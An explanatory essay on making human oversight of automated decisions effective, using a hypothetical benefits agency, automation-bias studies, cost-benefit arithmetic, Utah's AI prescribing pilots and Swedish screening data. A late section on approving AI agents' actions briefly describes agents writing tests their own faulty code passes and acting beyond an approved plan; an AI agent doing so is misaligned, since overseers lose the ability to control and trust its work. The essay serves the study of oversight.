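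An agency that has overseers judge a case before seeing the system's output should therefore ask "What is your decision?" rather than "Do you confirm?", and save the first judgement. If that judgement differs from the system's output, a second person could decide the case, since asking the first overseer to reconsider may only lead her to accept the system's mistake.

Showing advice less often has had disappointing results. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When people could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it in about a quarter of cases and did no better overall than when they always saw it. They asked when they were unsure, and then tended to follow the advice whether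 it was right or wrong. Adding a score for how similar the faces were did not help, and people who asked for the score did worse than those who didn't.

In the third experiment, people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI but not significantly more often than when they always saw its advice. But in about a quarter of the cases that the AI got wrong, people had already made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. This would be a serious problem for the benefits agency, because an overseer who reads the same payroll record as the system may well draw the same conclusion. She needs a source the system doesn't have, such as the employer's phone number.

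### Reasons, warnings and training

Explanations help overseers when checking an answer takes less effort than working it out from scratch. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only under this condition. The explanation "One payment from her former employer in April and none since" meets it because an overseer can check it with one call. A chart of 40 weighted factors doesn't, and may only make a wrong answer look well supported.

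A system can also send a person only the cases it is uncertain about. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts alone. If it has several, a person picks from them, and for some tasks this makes the joint decisions more accurate. The method suits a choice among many diagnoses better than a choice between granting and refusing, where a set with both answers only shows that the system is uncertain. It also wouldn't have helped the warehouse worker if the system was confident that she had a job.

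Some designers interrupt people before they can accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, people often found the most effective interruptions frustrating or cumbersome. In an experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three such measures reduced the bias from AI recommendations. The measures did least for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. An agency should try an interruption on a few hundred files before adding it to every case, because one that doesn't work still takes time and annoys the staff.

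Training on cases that the system got wrong is often recommended, including by Sterz and colleagues and by Darapaneni and colleagues. But Sterz and colleagues accept that training has had inconsistent effects, and the AI-trained doctors in the 2025 trial still did worse when a chatbot's advice contained errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which is more specific than a general course on AI. For the benefits agency, the best material would be its own cancelled decisions, such as the refusal over holiday pay and the stoppage over a mistyped tax number. Trainers should mix these with correct refusals, or staff may just learn to override more often.

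### Staying attentive

Self-control means the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which so little happens that no normal person could keep paying attention. A reliable system makes this worse, because people who see no mistakes for months come to believe that checking is unnecessary.

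A caseload limit therefore deals with only half the problem. Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic control supervisors who watch how busy each sector of airspace is, and split crowded sectors between controllers or merge quiet ones so that nobody has too much or too little to do. A supervisor at the benefits agency could move files between overseers in the same way. When every overseer has a full caseload, the supervisor should be able to hold back refusals instead of shortening reviews.

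Darapaneni and colleagues want a workload that leaves people time to deliberate. No general figure exists for how many files that is, so the agency has to time some proper checks, including the phone calls, and base the limit on those times.

### What overseers ask for

Hardly anyone asks overseers how they would like to work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that did so with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

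Participants in all four groups began by regrading the answers themselves and comparing the results. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI might wrongly fail, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group.

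The participants wanted to know exactly what their job was, to understand how the AI reached its grades and where it was weak, to contribute something that mattered, and to have contact with other people and even with the AI. They then designed their own screens on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade, because it tempted them to regrade everything. All the groups included ways to sort or filter the answers, and one participant wanted to start with those where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". One group added a "Board of Shame" for strange answers. That is unkind to the students, but a weekly meeting about odd cases would serve the same purpose at a benefits agency.

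The workshops did not test whether these screens would help anyone catch more mistakes, and some of the ideas would create other problems. Without a decision on each file, the agency could not show that a person had considered a particular refusal, so that refusal would probably count as solely automated. Sorting by confidence hides mistakes in the system's high-confidence decisions. Some participants wanted a humanlike AI colleague to share responsibility with, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias.

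An agency can easily meet the first request by telling its overseers, "Your job is to find people whom the system has wrongly refused." This is clearer than "review outputs" and gives them a reason to care.

### Incentives that stop people overriding

An overseer has fitting intentions if she means to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Ill will can prevent this, as when a racist overseer of university admissions marks down applicants whom the system ranked highly. More often, the cause is the job itself. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both hire the best candidates and prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper.

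Productivity targets create a similar conflict. Suppose an overseer at the benefits agency has to get through 100 refusals in an eight-hour day. Agreeing with one takes four minutes, while overriding one takes 24, because she has to phone an employer and write up the result. Agreeing with all of them would leave her 80 minutes, enough to override four instead, since each override takes 20 minutes longer. If five refusals are wrong, she can't correct them all without missing her target, and every call that confirms a refusal also uses up spare time. Gaube and colleagues warn about targets that reward quick acceptance, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that under such a target, overriding must not harm anyone's career.

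Punishing overrides that turn out to be wrong has the same effect, because wrong overrides are easier to detect than wrong agreements. If an overseer overrides a refusal and grants support to someone who has a job, payroll data will probably reveal the mistake, and her name is on the file. If she approves a wrong refusal, the claimant may never complain, and she can point to the system's recommendation, so a cautious overseer will learn to agree with the system. The agency should instead have a senior colleague recheck a random sample of both agreements and overrides, and judge whether each decision was reasonable given what the overseer could see.

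Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they don't have a good explanation ready. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend requiring a written reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. One line is enough if it names a fact, such as "employer confirms she still works there". The software could reject "Agree with system", since it gives no reason.

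Some indirect evidence suggests that motivation matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with signs of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that much of the bias may come from people having no reason to check properly. But the studies also differed in other ways, and incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings were experts at a familiar task.

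### Dividing the work between several people

Gaube and colleagues show how several people can share oversight of an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. The system transcribes speech badly when the sound is poor, and worse when the applicant's first language isn't English. A hiring manager checks individual applicants using a tool that warns of bad audio and transcription errors, and can ignore the score. A technician watches the results for whole groups of applicants. A compliance officer decides whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the system, and all three report problems to one another.

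This division makes sense because a garbled transcript is visible in one applicant's file, while a tendency to mark down non-native speakers may only show up in the totals. But the hiring manager also has to fill jobs quickly, which creates the conflict of duties that Sterz and colleagues describe. The example also gives her no power to stop the system, though she may be the first to see it fail. It would be better to let her pause it for her own vacancy until the technician has checked it.

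Gaube and colleagues listed who did what in this example and noticed that two designated overseers might each leave the checking to the other. A second reviewer at the benefits agency creates the same risk. If the first knows that someone else will look, and the second knows that someone already has, the two together may check less than one would alone. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first one's answer, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches. Better still, one could read the file while the other phones the employer, so that they don't both rely on the same payroll record. The experiments above did not measure what a second reviewer adds, so the agency should try this on a sample of refusals first.

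### Making blame follow control

Clause 3.2 of Russia's *AI Ethics Code* forbids AI actors from transferring "responsible moral choice" to AI systems or delegating responsibility for the consequences to them. A person, either an individual or a legal entity such as a company, must always answer for all the consequences. However, the clause does not stop a company from assigning that responsibility to a junior employee.

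The rest of the Code offers some protection against that. Clause 3.2 encourages AI actors to determine responsibility by role, and clause 2.2 adds that each participant's real influence on the damage should count. These are the right principles, but they are only recommendations.

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when organisations ignore them. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if she had little control over what happened. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation that, in aviation, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame if the autopilot has not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognises. The same could happen at the benefits agency, because the software applied its rule correctly and so the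 overseer's signature looks like the only mistake.

These cases are harder when the operator really is at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) accepts that the driver was negligent, but points out that she alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. She pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. The nearest operator is also often the easiest person to sue. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a work on military teams, uses the term "moral injury" for the lasting distress operators can suffer when they carry the blame for something they could not have caused alone.

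The four conditions offer a fairer test of responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for an outcome if she had the first three, which are power, knowledge and self-control. Several people can meet this test at once. Intentions are not part of it, so the racist admissions overseer is fully responsible even though her oversight is worthless. An overseer who never opens a file knows nothing about it and might seem to escape responsibility, so the knowledge condition should cover what she could have found out with the screen and the time she had.

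Applied to the warehouse worker's refusal, the test gives different answers depending on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who should bear the blame |
|---|---|
| The provider knew that the system reads holiday pay as wages and told nobody | The provider |
| The provider warned the agency, but managers did not tell the overseers | The agency's managers |
| The overseer knew about the weakness but had 72 seconds per file | The managers who set the caseload |
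| The overseer had the warning, the payment record and enough time, but approved the refusal without looking | The overseer, along with her managers if their targets encouraged it |
| The overseer phoned the employer, who wrongly said that the woman still worked there | Nobody at the agency or the provider |

In every row, the agency should put things right for the claimant before deciding who was at fault. Otherwise she would have to work that out herself before anyone paid her.

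The agency should agree on this division in writing before the system goes live, because people may not assign blame sensibly on their own. In the drone experiment, participants who had no real choice felt less responsible for the crash but did not hold the developer any more responsible. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes providers that disclaim the harm their systems cause while the human in the loop takes on the liability. An agency should refuse any term in the provider's contract that makes the agency liable for every error merely because its staff review the outputs.

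Finally, investigators need to know what information the overseer had. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of logs that record both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. By the time anyone investigates the refusal, the employer will have explained the holiday pay and the mistake will look obvious. A saved copy of the overseer's screen would show whether it was obvious to her at the time.

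## How much human review is worth its cost

Giving overseers enough time for each case, adding second reviewers and phoning employers all cost money, so the benefits agency has to decide which cases warrant them. It needs to consider how much harm each error does as well as how many errors there are, because one wrong decision may leave a family without a home while another costs someone a few euros. Putting a price on mistakes and on the overseer's time gives the agency a rule for deciding each case.

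### The rule for one case

The rule needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the system's decision is wrong;
- d, the detection rate;
- f, the false-override rate;
- H, the harm in euros from a wrong final decision;
- c, the cost of reviewing the case.

Without review, the expected harm is p × H. With review, the final decision can be wrong in two ways. The system may be wrong and the overseer may miss it, which has an expected harm of p × (1 − d) × H. Or the system may be right and the overseer may overturn it, which has an expected harm of (1 − p) × f × H. The gain from review is the harm without it minus the harm with it, and review pays if this gain exceeds its cost:

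p × d × H − (1 − p) × f × H > c

Suppose the agency's overseers catch 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 2% of correct ones. A wrong decision does €2,000 of harm on average. A review takes 15 minutes and costs €15, including overheads. If 5% of the system's decisions are wrong, reviewing a case prevents an average of €60 of harm and causes €38. The net benefit is €22, or €7 after paying for the review.

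If only 2% are wrong, the corrected errors are worth €24 a case and the new ones cost about €39. Review would then do harm even if the overseers worked for nothing. Solving the rule for p shows where the agency breaks even:

p = (f + c/H) / (d + f)

With the agency's numbers, the break-even point is about 4.4%. The result depends heavily on f, because most of the decisions overseers see are correct. In the study of 200 knee scans, clinicians caught 67% of the AI's errors and wrongly changed about 1% of its correct diagnoses. Overseers that good would lower the break-even point to about 2.6%. The agency also has to recalculate whenever its supplier improves the system, because review that was worth paying for last year may now make the results worse.

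### Reviewing only the riskiest tenth

The agency can treat riskier cases differently. Suppose it can rank its 100,000 yearly decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, and the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors. Then 3,000 of those 10,000 decisions are wrong, so p is 30% and each review gains €317.

| | No review | Review of every case | Review of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
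| Cases reviewed | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 0 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Correct decisions wrongly changed | 0 | 1,900 | 140 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 5,000 | 3,900 | 3,340 |
| Cost of review | €0 | €1.5 million | €150,000 |
| Net gain | €0 | €0.7 million | €3.17 million |
| Overseers needed | 0 | About 17 | Fewer than 2 |

The staffing figures are based on each overseer spending 1,500 hours a year on reviews. Reviewing every decision takes 25,000 hours, and reviewing only the riskiest tenth takes 2,500.

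Reviewing fewer cases leaves fewer errors. The other 90,000 decisions have an error rate of only 2.2%, well below the break-even point, so overseers who review them introduce more errors than they correct. Each of those reviews loses about €27.

The ranking doesn't have to be very good. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth of cases beats reviewing them all as long as that tenth contains a little over 20% of the errors, about twice the share in a random tenth. A more serious worry is that doubtful cases may be harder for people too. If overseers caught only 30% of the errors in the riskiest tenth and wrongly changed 10% of the correct decisions, the gain would fall from €317 to €25 a case. The agency should therefore give these files to its best overseers and let them spend more than 15 minutes on each.

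### Errors that a risk score misses

A risk score is usually based on errors that someone has already found. If no claimant has ever complained about holiday pay, the score has no basis for ranking such cases as risky. The system that refused the warehouse worker may have assigned a high probability to her having a job, and a ranking based on that probability would have put her case among the 90,000 decisions that nobody reads.

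A better ranking would also use signs of error that don't depend on the system's confidence. She stated in her application that she had no job, but the payroll record showed wages. A simple rule could send every such conflict to a person, though it would catch only errors that make records conflict.

The American College of Physicians has raised the same objection to automatic prescription renewals, because a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. In those cases, the renewal looks routine because the new symptom isn't in the record yet.

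Random sampling is the best protection against this. If the agency also reviewed 900 of its 90,000 low-risk decisions, the sample would contain about 20 errors, and overseers would catch about 12. Under the rule, these reviews would lose about €25,000 a year. But if three of those 12 errors involved holiday pay, the agency could search its records for everyone else with the same problem. That search makes the sample worth its cost. Like any spot check, the sample doesn't change the legal position of the other 89,100 people.

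### What waiting costs

The €15 leaves out the time that claimants spend waiting. If review delays each new application by two days, and each day costs the average claimant €5 in borrowing and late fees, a review costs €25 in total. Full review then loses €3 a case instead of gaining €7. For the riskiest tenth, the gain falls only from €317 to €307.

Waits also grow quickly when staff have little slack. An overseer with 1,500 hours a year, spread over 250 working days, can do 24 reviews a day. Seventeen overseers can handle 408 cases a day, and 400 come in. If one of them is ill for a week, 80 cases pile up, and the team needs ten working days to clear them. An agency that reviews everything should budget for at least one more overseer than its caseload strictly requires.

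When the agency plans to stop an existing payment, it has to keep paying during the review. It will be tempted to shorten these reviews in particular, although waiting harms the claimant least in these cases.

### Whose harm counts

Using the €2,000 average for every error assumes that a wrong refusal is no worse than a wrong grant. Suppose a wrong refusal does €6,000 of harm, because some people fall into debt or lose their homes, while a wrong grant still costs €2,000. If 2% of refusals are wrong, reviewing them gains about €18 a case. If a wrong refusal also cost €2,000, the same reviews would lose €30 a case. This is a strong argument for estimating the two kinds of harm separately, and for reviewing refusals even when the system is fairly accurate.

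An average also hides differences between claimants. A single parent with rent due on Friday can't wait for a wrong refusal to be corrected the way someone with savings can. The agency could move a case up the ranking if the claimant reports having no other income or being behind on the rent. It would have to ask, because the payroll and tax data don't show this.

Whoever chooses H largely decides how much review there will be. If the agency's directors set it at €500, then at a 5% error rate reviewing every case loses €9.50 a case, and a report to the minister could recommend abolishing the overseers. A bank that counted only its own losses from a wrongly refused loan might set H even lower, since it loses some interest while the applicant may lose a house. An organisation that uses this rule should publish its figure for H and ask debt advisers or a claimants' group whether it is realistic.

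Accuracy is also only one reason to want a human reviewer. The rule leaves out the value of being heard, which Huq's case for well-calibrated machine decisions did not fully address either. A claimant who wants to explain herself to a person has a claim to do so even if the review costs more than it saves. Meeting that claim is not very expensive. The agency refuses about 25,000 applications a year. If one refused applicant in ten asked for a review and each review took an hour, the cost would be €150,000, the same as for reviewing the riskiest tenth.

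### When the law requires a person in every decision

The rule can conflict with the law. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies and no exception does, an organisation needs meaningful human involvement in each significant decision. It can't defend skipping review of the safest 90% in court by arguing that review would have introduced more errors than it removed.

Britain has largely removed this conflict by replacing its version of Article 22. A British agency may now review only its riskiest cases, provided that it tells everyone else about the automated decision and has a person review it on request. The limits on using health data and other sensitive information still apply.

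A good argument for the stricter law is that a legal right belongs to each person, and the warehouse worker gains nothing from a policy that minimises total harm. A fixed requirement also prevents an agency from choosing a low H to justify removing its overseers. However, some people will receive wrong decisions because an overseer changed a correct one, and they have rights too. On balance, a strict requirement makes most sense for refusals and other decisions that are hard to reverse, where H is already high enough to justify review even at low error rates.

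An organisation that must review every decision may be tempted to rush. If one overseer gets through all 400 daily decisions in her six hours of reviewing, each review takes 54 seconds and costs €0.90. Suppose she catches 15% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions. At an error rate of 5%, her corrections are worth an average of €15 per case and her new errors cost €19, so the agency would do better with no review. Such quick reviews would probably not be meaningful in law either.

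Reducing wrong overrides is more useful. If the agency's overseers had to confirm a fact with an employer or the claimant before changing a decision, the false-override rate might fall from 2% to 0.5%. Reviewing the safest 90% would then gain about €2 a case, if the detection rate and the cost stayed the same. The gain is small, but obeying the law would no longer make the decisions worse.

### How much organisations check

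The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what its new guidance would cost and achieve, cites government survey figures on human oversight. Among British organisations that use AI, 84% reported checking its outputs, 67% reported checking them significantly and only 2% reported no oversight. In 2024, 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, where systems decide alone, though the share was 10% among large firms.

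Finance uses more automation. In 2024, 75% of British financial firms used AI, and 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of the automated ones were fully autonomous. The firms rated 62% of the automated uses as low in importance, though credit scoring was among those they rated higher.

These figures probably overstate how much effective review there is. They come from what organisations report about themselves, and the ICO found in its work on recruitment that many employers wrongly believed a person was making their decisions. According to the assessment, many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", which keeps them out of the automated category. The surveys also cover all kinds of AI, so a marketing team that proofreads a chatbot's text counts as checking outputs. Even a firm that checks every output can't tell whether the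 checking is worth its cost unless it knows how many errors it catches.

Savings from automation are easier to measure than the harm it causes. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, estimates that its algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. A full account would subtract the harm to honest claimants whom the algorithms flag, but most of that harm falls outside the department's budget.

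### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a compromise in which human review covers every case at first and loosens as evidence accumulates. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company. One agreement lets Nolla Health use AI to diagnose mild and moderate acne and issue a first prescription without a doctor's appointment. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

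ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three stages of human review. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a person. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious harm to any patient and the state's written approval.

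According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, missing a benchmark "stops the advance". After a severe reaction or a critical system failure, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and immediately return to having doctors review every prescription. Patients can ask for a doctor at any time at no charge. The office is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm is to undo. Nolla's system may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels and must turn away or refer children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

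This follows the cost rule quite closely. The restrictions keep H low. Nobody knows p at the start, so early reviews are valuable for showing how much review the system will need later, as well as for correcting errors. Review can also become stricter again, which would be difficult for agencies that have already dismissed their overseers.

The thresholds are less convincing. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100 patients. The 95% agreement rate doesn't directly measure accuracy, since the doctors and the AI can make the same mistake.

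Utah's older pilot shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between doctors and AI. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

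If the second doctors were right, the first ones had held up about 6% of the appropriate renewals. That is three times the false-override rate assumed for the benefits agency. At a 6% rate, the agency would need an error rate above 10% for reviewing every decision to be worthwhile. The comparison is rough, because asking for more information is milder than refusing a renewal. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in getting its renewals approved. The state has started an independent review.

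Doctors also thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons instead of renewing the prescription. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but a fairly high share of unnecessary escalations may be acceptable, because they cause patients some delay while a wrong renewal can injure them.

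A third company, Legion Health, faces stricter thresholds for renewing psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the company's first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which a doctor reviews afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have fallen short, although the two companies renew different drugs. Thresholds this high may pressure the reviewing doctors, because each objection they raise brings the company closer to failing.

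In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after the system was live. The state refused but set up a joint working group. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions under federal law, which Utah can't waive, such as whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

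A benefits agency could copy the stages, but it should not use the last one for refusals. Someone with the wrong acne cream can stop using it and message a doctor, but if the agency checked only 10% of refusals after they took effect, the other 90% of refused claimants would go without money until they complained. Any agency could still use one term from Utah's agreement with Nolla. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company's terms of service from excluding or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

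### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that an organisation can safely concentrate review on risky cases comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Hospital Healthcare reports that scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high. One or two radiologists read the images, depending on the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

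About 90% of the examinations in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in that group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists in the AI group still found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

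Finding more cancers at screening is not proof of success, since some of them might never have caused harm. The main test was therefore how many women received a diagnosis between screening rounds, or within two years, after screening had found nothing. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report these results:

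| | Screening with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which Lund University described in its headline as fewer missed cancers. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it did. The increase in the share of cancers detected is statistically significant, so there is stronger evidence that screening became more sensitive.

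In terms of the cost rule, the trial measured the value of a second reader. That value was apparently so low for most women that removing the second reader did no detectable harm, though the AI's marks may have helped the remaining radiologist enough to make up for the loss. The trial can't separate these two explanations. It also didn't test screening without a radiologist, since at least one still looked at every examination.

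Ordinary screening programmes have had similar results. According to the same review, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings when radiologists began using AI, while false alarms and workload both fell by about a third. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening.

This trial was possible because missed cancers usually come to light eventually, and a health service can count them. The benefits agency lacks that advantage, because a claimant who was wrongly refused may borrow money, find another job and never contact the agency again. Before it withdraws overseers from low-risk refusals, the agency should phone a random sample of refused claimants a few months after their refusal to find out whether they had been entitled to support.

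### Approving what AI agents do

So far, each case has involved one decision. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task by using other software, may take dozens of actions on one case. An agent investigating the warehouse worker's payroll record might open her file, search the tax data, compare dates, write to her former employer, read the reply, change her status and send her a letter. If it took 40 actions and an employee spent 30 seconds approving each, the approvals would take 20 minutes, longer than an overseer takes to review the whole case.

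Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Over time, overseers lose practice at the work itself and become less able to notice when the agent does it badly, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals may do lasting damage if developers later use them as feedback to train the next system.

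The position paper draws on other people's research, so it doesn't measure how fast attention declines. But the cost rule suggests why the decline matters. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's actions is wrong, the employee catches 60% of the wrong ones, and wrongly rejecting an action costs almost nothing because the agent can try again. A 30-second approval that costs €0.50 is then worth its cost only if a mistake would do more than about €83 of harm. If constant prompts reduce the detection rate to 10%, that threshold rises to €500. Asking for approval of harmless actions therefore makes the important approvals less valuable.

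Software developers have more experience with agents than most people, and they have found ways to ration their attention. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day. The developers oversaw agents in four ways. They restricted what the agent could do before giving it a task, planned the task with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Earlier research had mostly described the last two.

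Restrictions and plans save developers effort because one decision covers many later actions. If an agent has no permission to delete a database, nobody has to reject the deletion. But the developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. They found agent-written code hard to check, and some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers choose efficient oversight over perfect oversight.

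That is reasonable if the tests are good and someone other than the agent has decided what they should cover. An agent that has misunderstood the task can write faulty code and tests that the code passes. Mitchell and colleagues cite another shortcut from the same interviews, in which developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An employee at the benefits agency who approved the plan "check employment and update the file" would not have approved telling the landlord, but she might assume she had approved everything the agent did afterward.

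The interviews show how these developers describe their work, but don't measure how many mistakes they missed. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users in well-equipped organisations, and expect people with less experience to find oversight harder.

Together, the two papers support asking for approval only when an action has serious consequences. Mitchell and colleagues call for "strategic points of friction", meaning interruptions placed where the overseer most needs to think. The benefits agency's agent could read files and compare dates without asking, but would need approval to change a claimant's status, send a letter or notify another body. That might mean three approvals instead of 40, and an employee could spend five minutes on each and still finish sooner than with 40 quick ones.

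The main objection is that a harmless step can cause a harmful one. If the agent misreads the payroll record at step four, the mistake matters only at step 38, when the agent asks for permission to send the refusal. An employee who sees only a well-written letter will probably approve it. The request should therefore show the facts behind the action, such as the April payment, its amount and the employer's reply, and where the agent found them. Many small actions can also add up to a large one. Changing one payment date needs little supervision, but an agent could change 5,000 overnight, so the agency should also limit how many minor changes an agent can make before it has to stop and ask.

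Someone also has to list in advance which actions are consequential, and first drafts tend to overstate how easily people can undo things. The agency can check its list by having an overseer read the complete logs of a few randomly chosen cases each week, including the actions that needed no approval. She adds any action that she finds harmed someone. She should also be able to remove actions when months of approvals have never prevented a mistake, or the number of prompts will rise back to 40.

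## How to test whether oversight works

If an overseer has approved outputs for months without catching a mistake, the system may have made none, or the overseer may have missed them all. The override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change, can't show which is true, though managers often look at it because software counts it automatically.

In the benefits agency, 5% of the system's decisions are wrong. Overseers who catch 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones override 4.9% of all cases. So would someone who picked 4.9% of the files by lottery and overturned those. Over 100,000 decisions, the results would be very different:

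| | The agency's overseers | Overriding at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 3,000 | 245 |
| Correct decisions wrongly changed | 1,900 | 4,655 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 3,900 | 9,410 |

Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If the supplier improves the system so that only 2% of its decisions are wrong, the same overseers, working just as well, will override 3.2%. A manager might conclude that the overseers had become careless. Setting a target for overrides would be worse, because staff could meet it by overturning decisions at random.

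The rate at which overseers change decisions is still useful as a warning sign. If they have changed nothing in 1,000 cases and about 5% of the system's decisions are wrong, they have missed about 50 errors.

### Planting errors with known answers

In a seeded test, an assessor adds cases with known answers to the overseers' ordinary queue and counts how many they get right. At the benefits agency, it could work like this:

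1. The assessor collects refusals that the agency has already cancelled and whose facts someone has confirmed, such as the one over holiday pay. She changes the names and dates so that nobody recognises them.
2. She gives each planted file the same sources as a real one. If overseers normally phone the employer, a colleague has to answer the number in the file.
3. She blocks the planted cases from reaching the printer, the payment system and outside bodies.
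4. She adds two a day to the 100 real refusals, which is too few to stand out. After 50 working days, the overseers have seen 100 planted errors.
5. She tells the overseers beforehand that tests take place, but not which files are planted. Afterwards she shows them what they missed.

Suppose an agency's overseers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. The 95% interval for their catch rate, calculated with Wilson's formula, runs from about 50% to 69%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that its overseers catch at least half of errors like these, but a rise to 65% in the next test could easily be chance. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted cases.

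The results are much too rough to rank individual overseers. If five overseers share the 100 cases and one catches 12 of her 20, the confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 39% to 78%.

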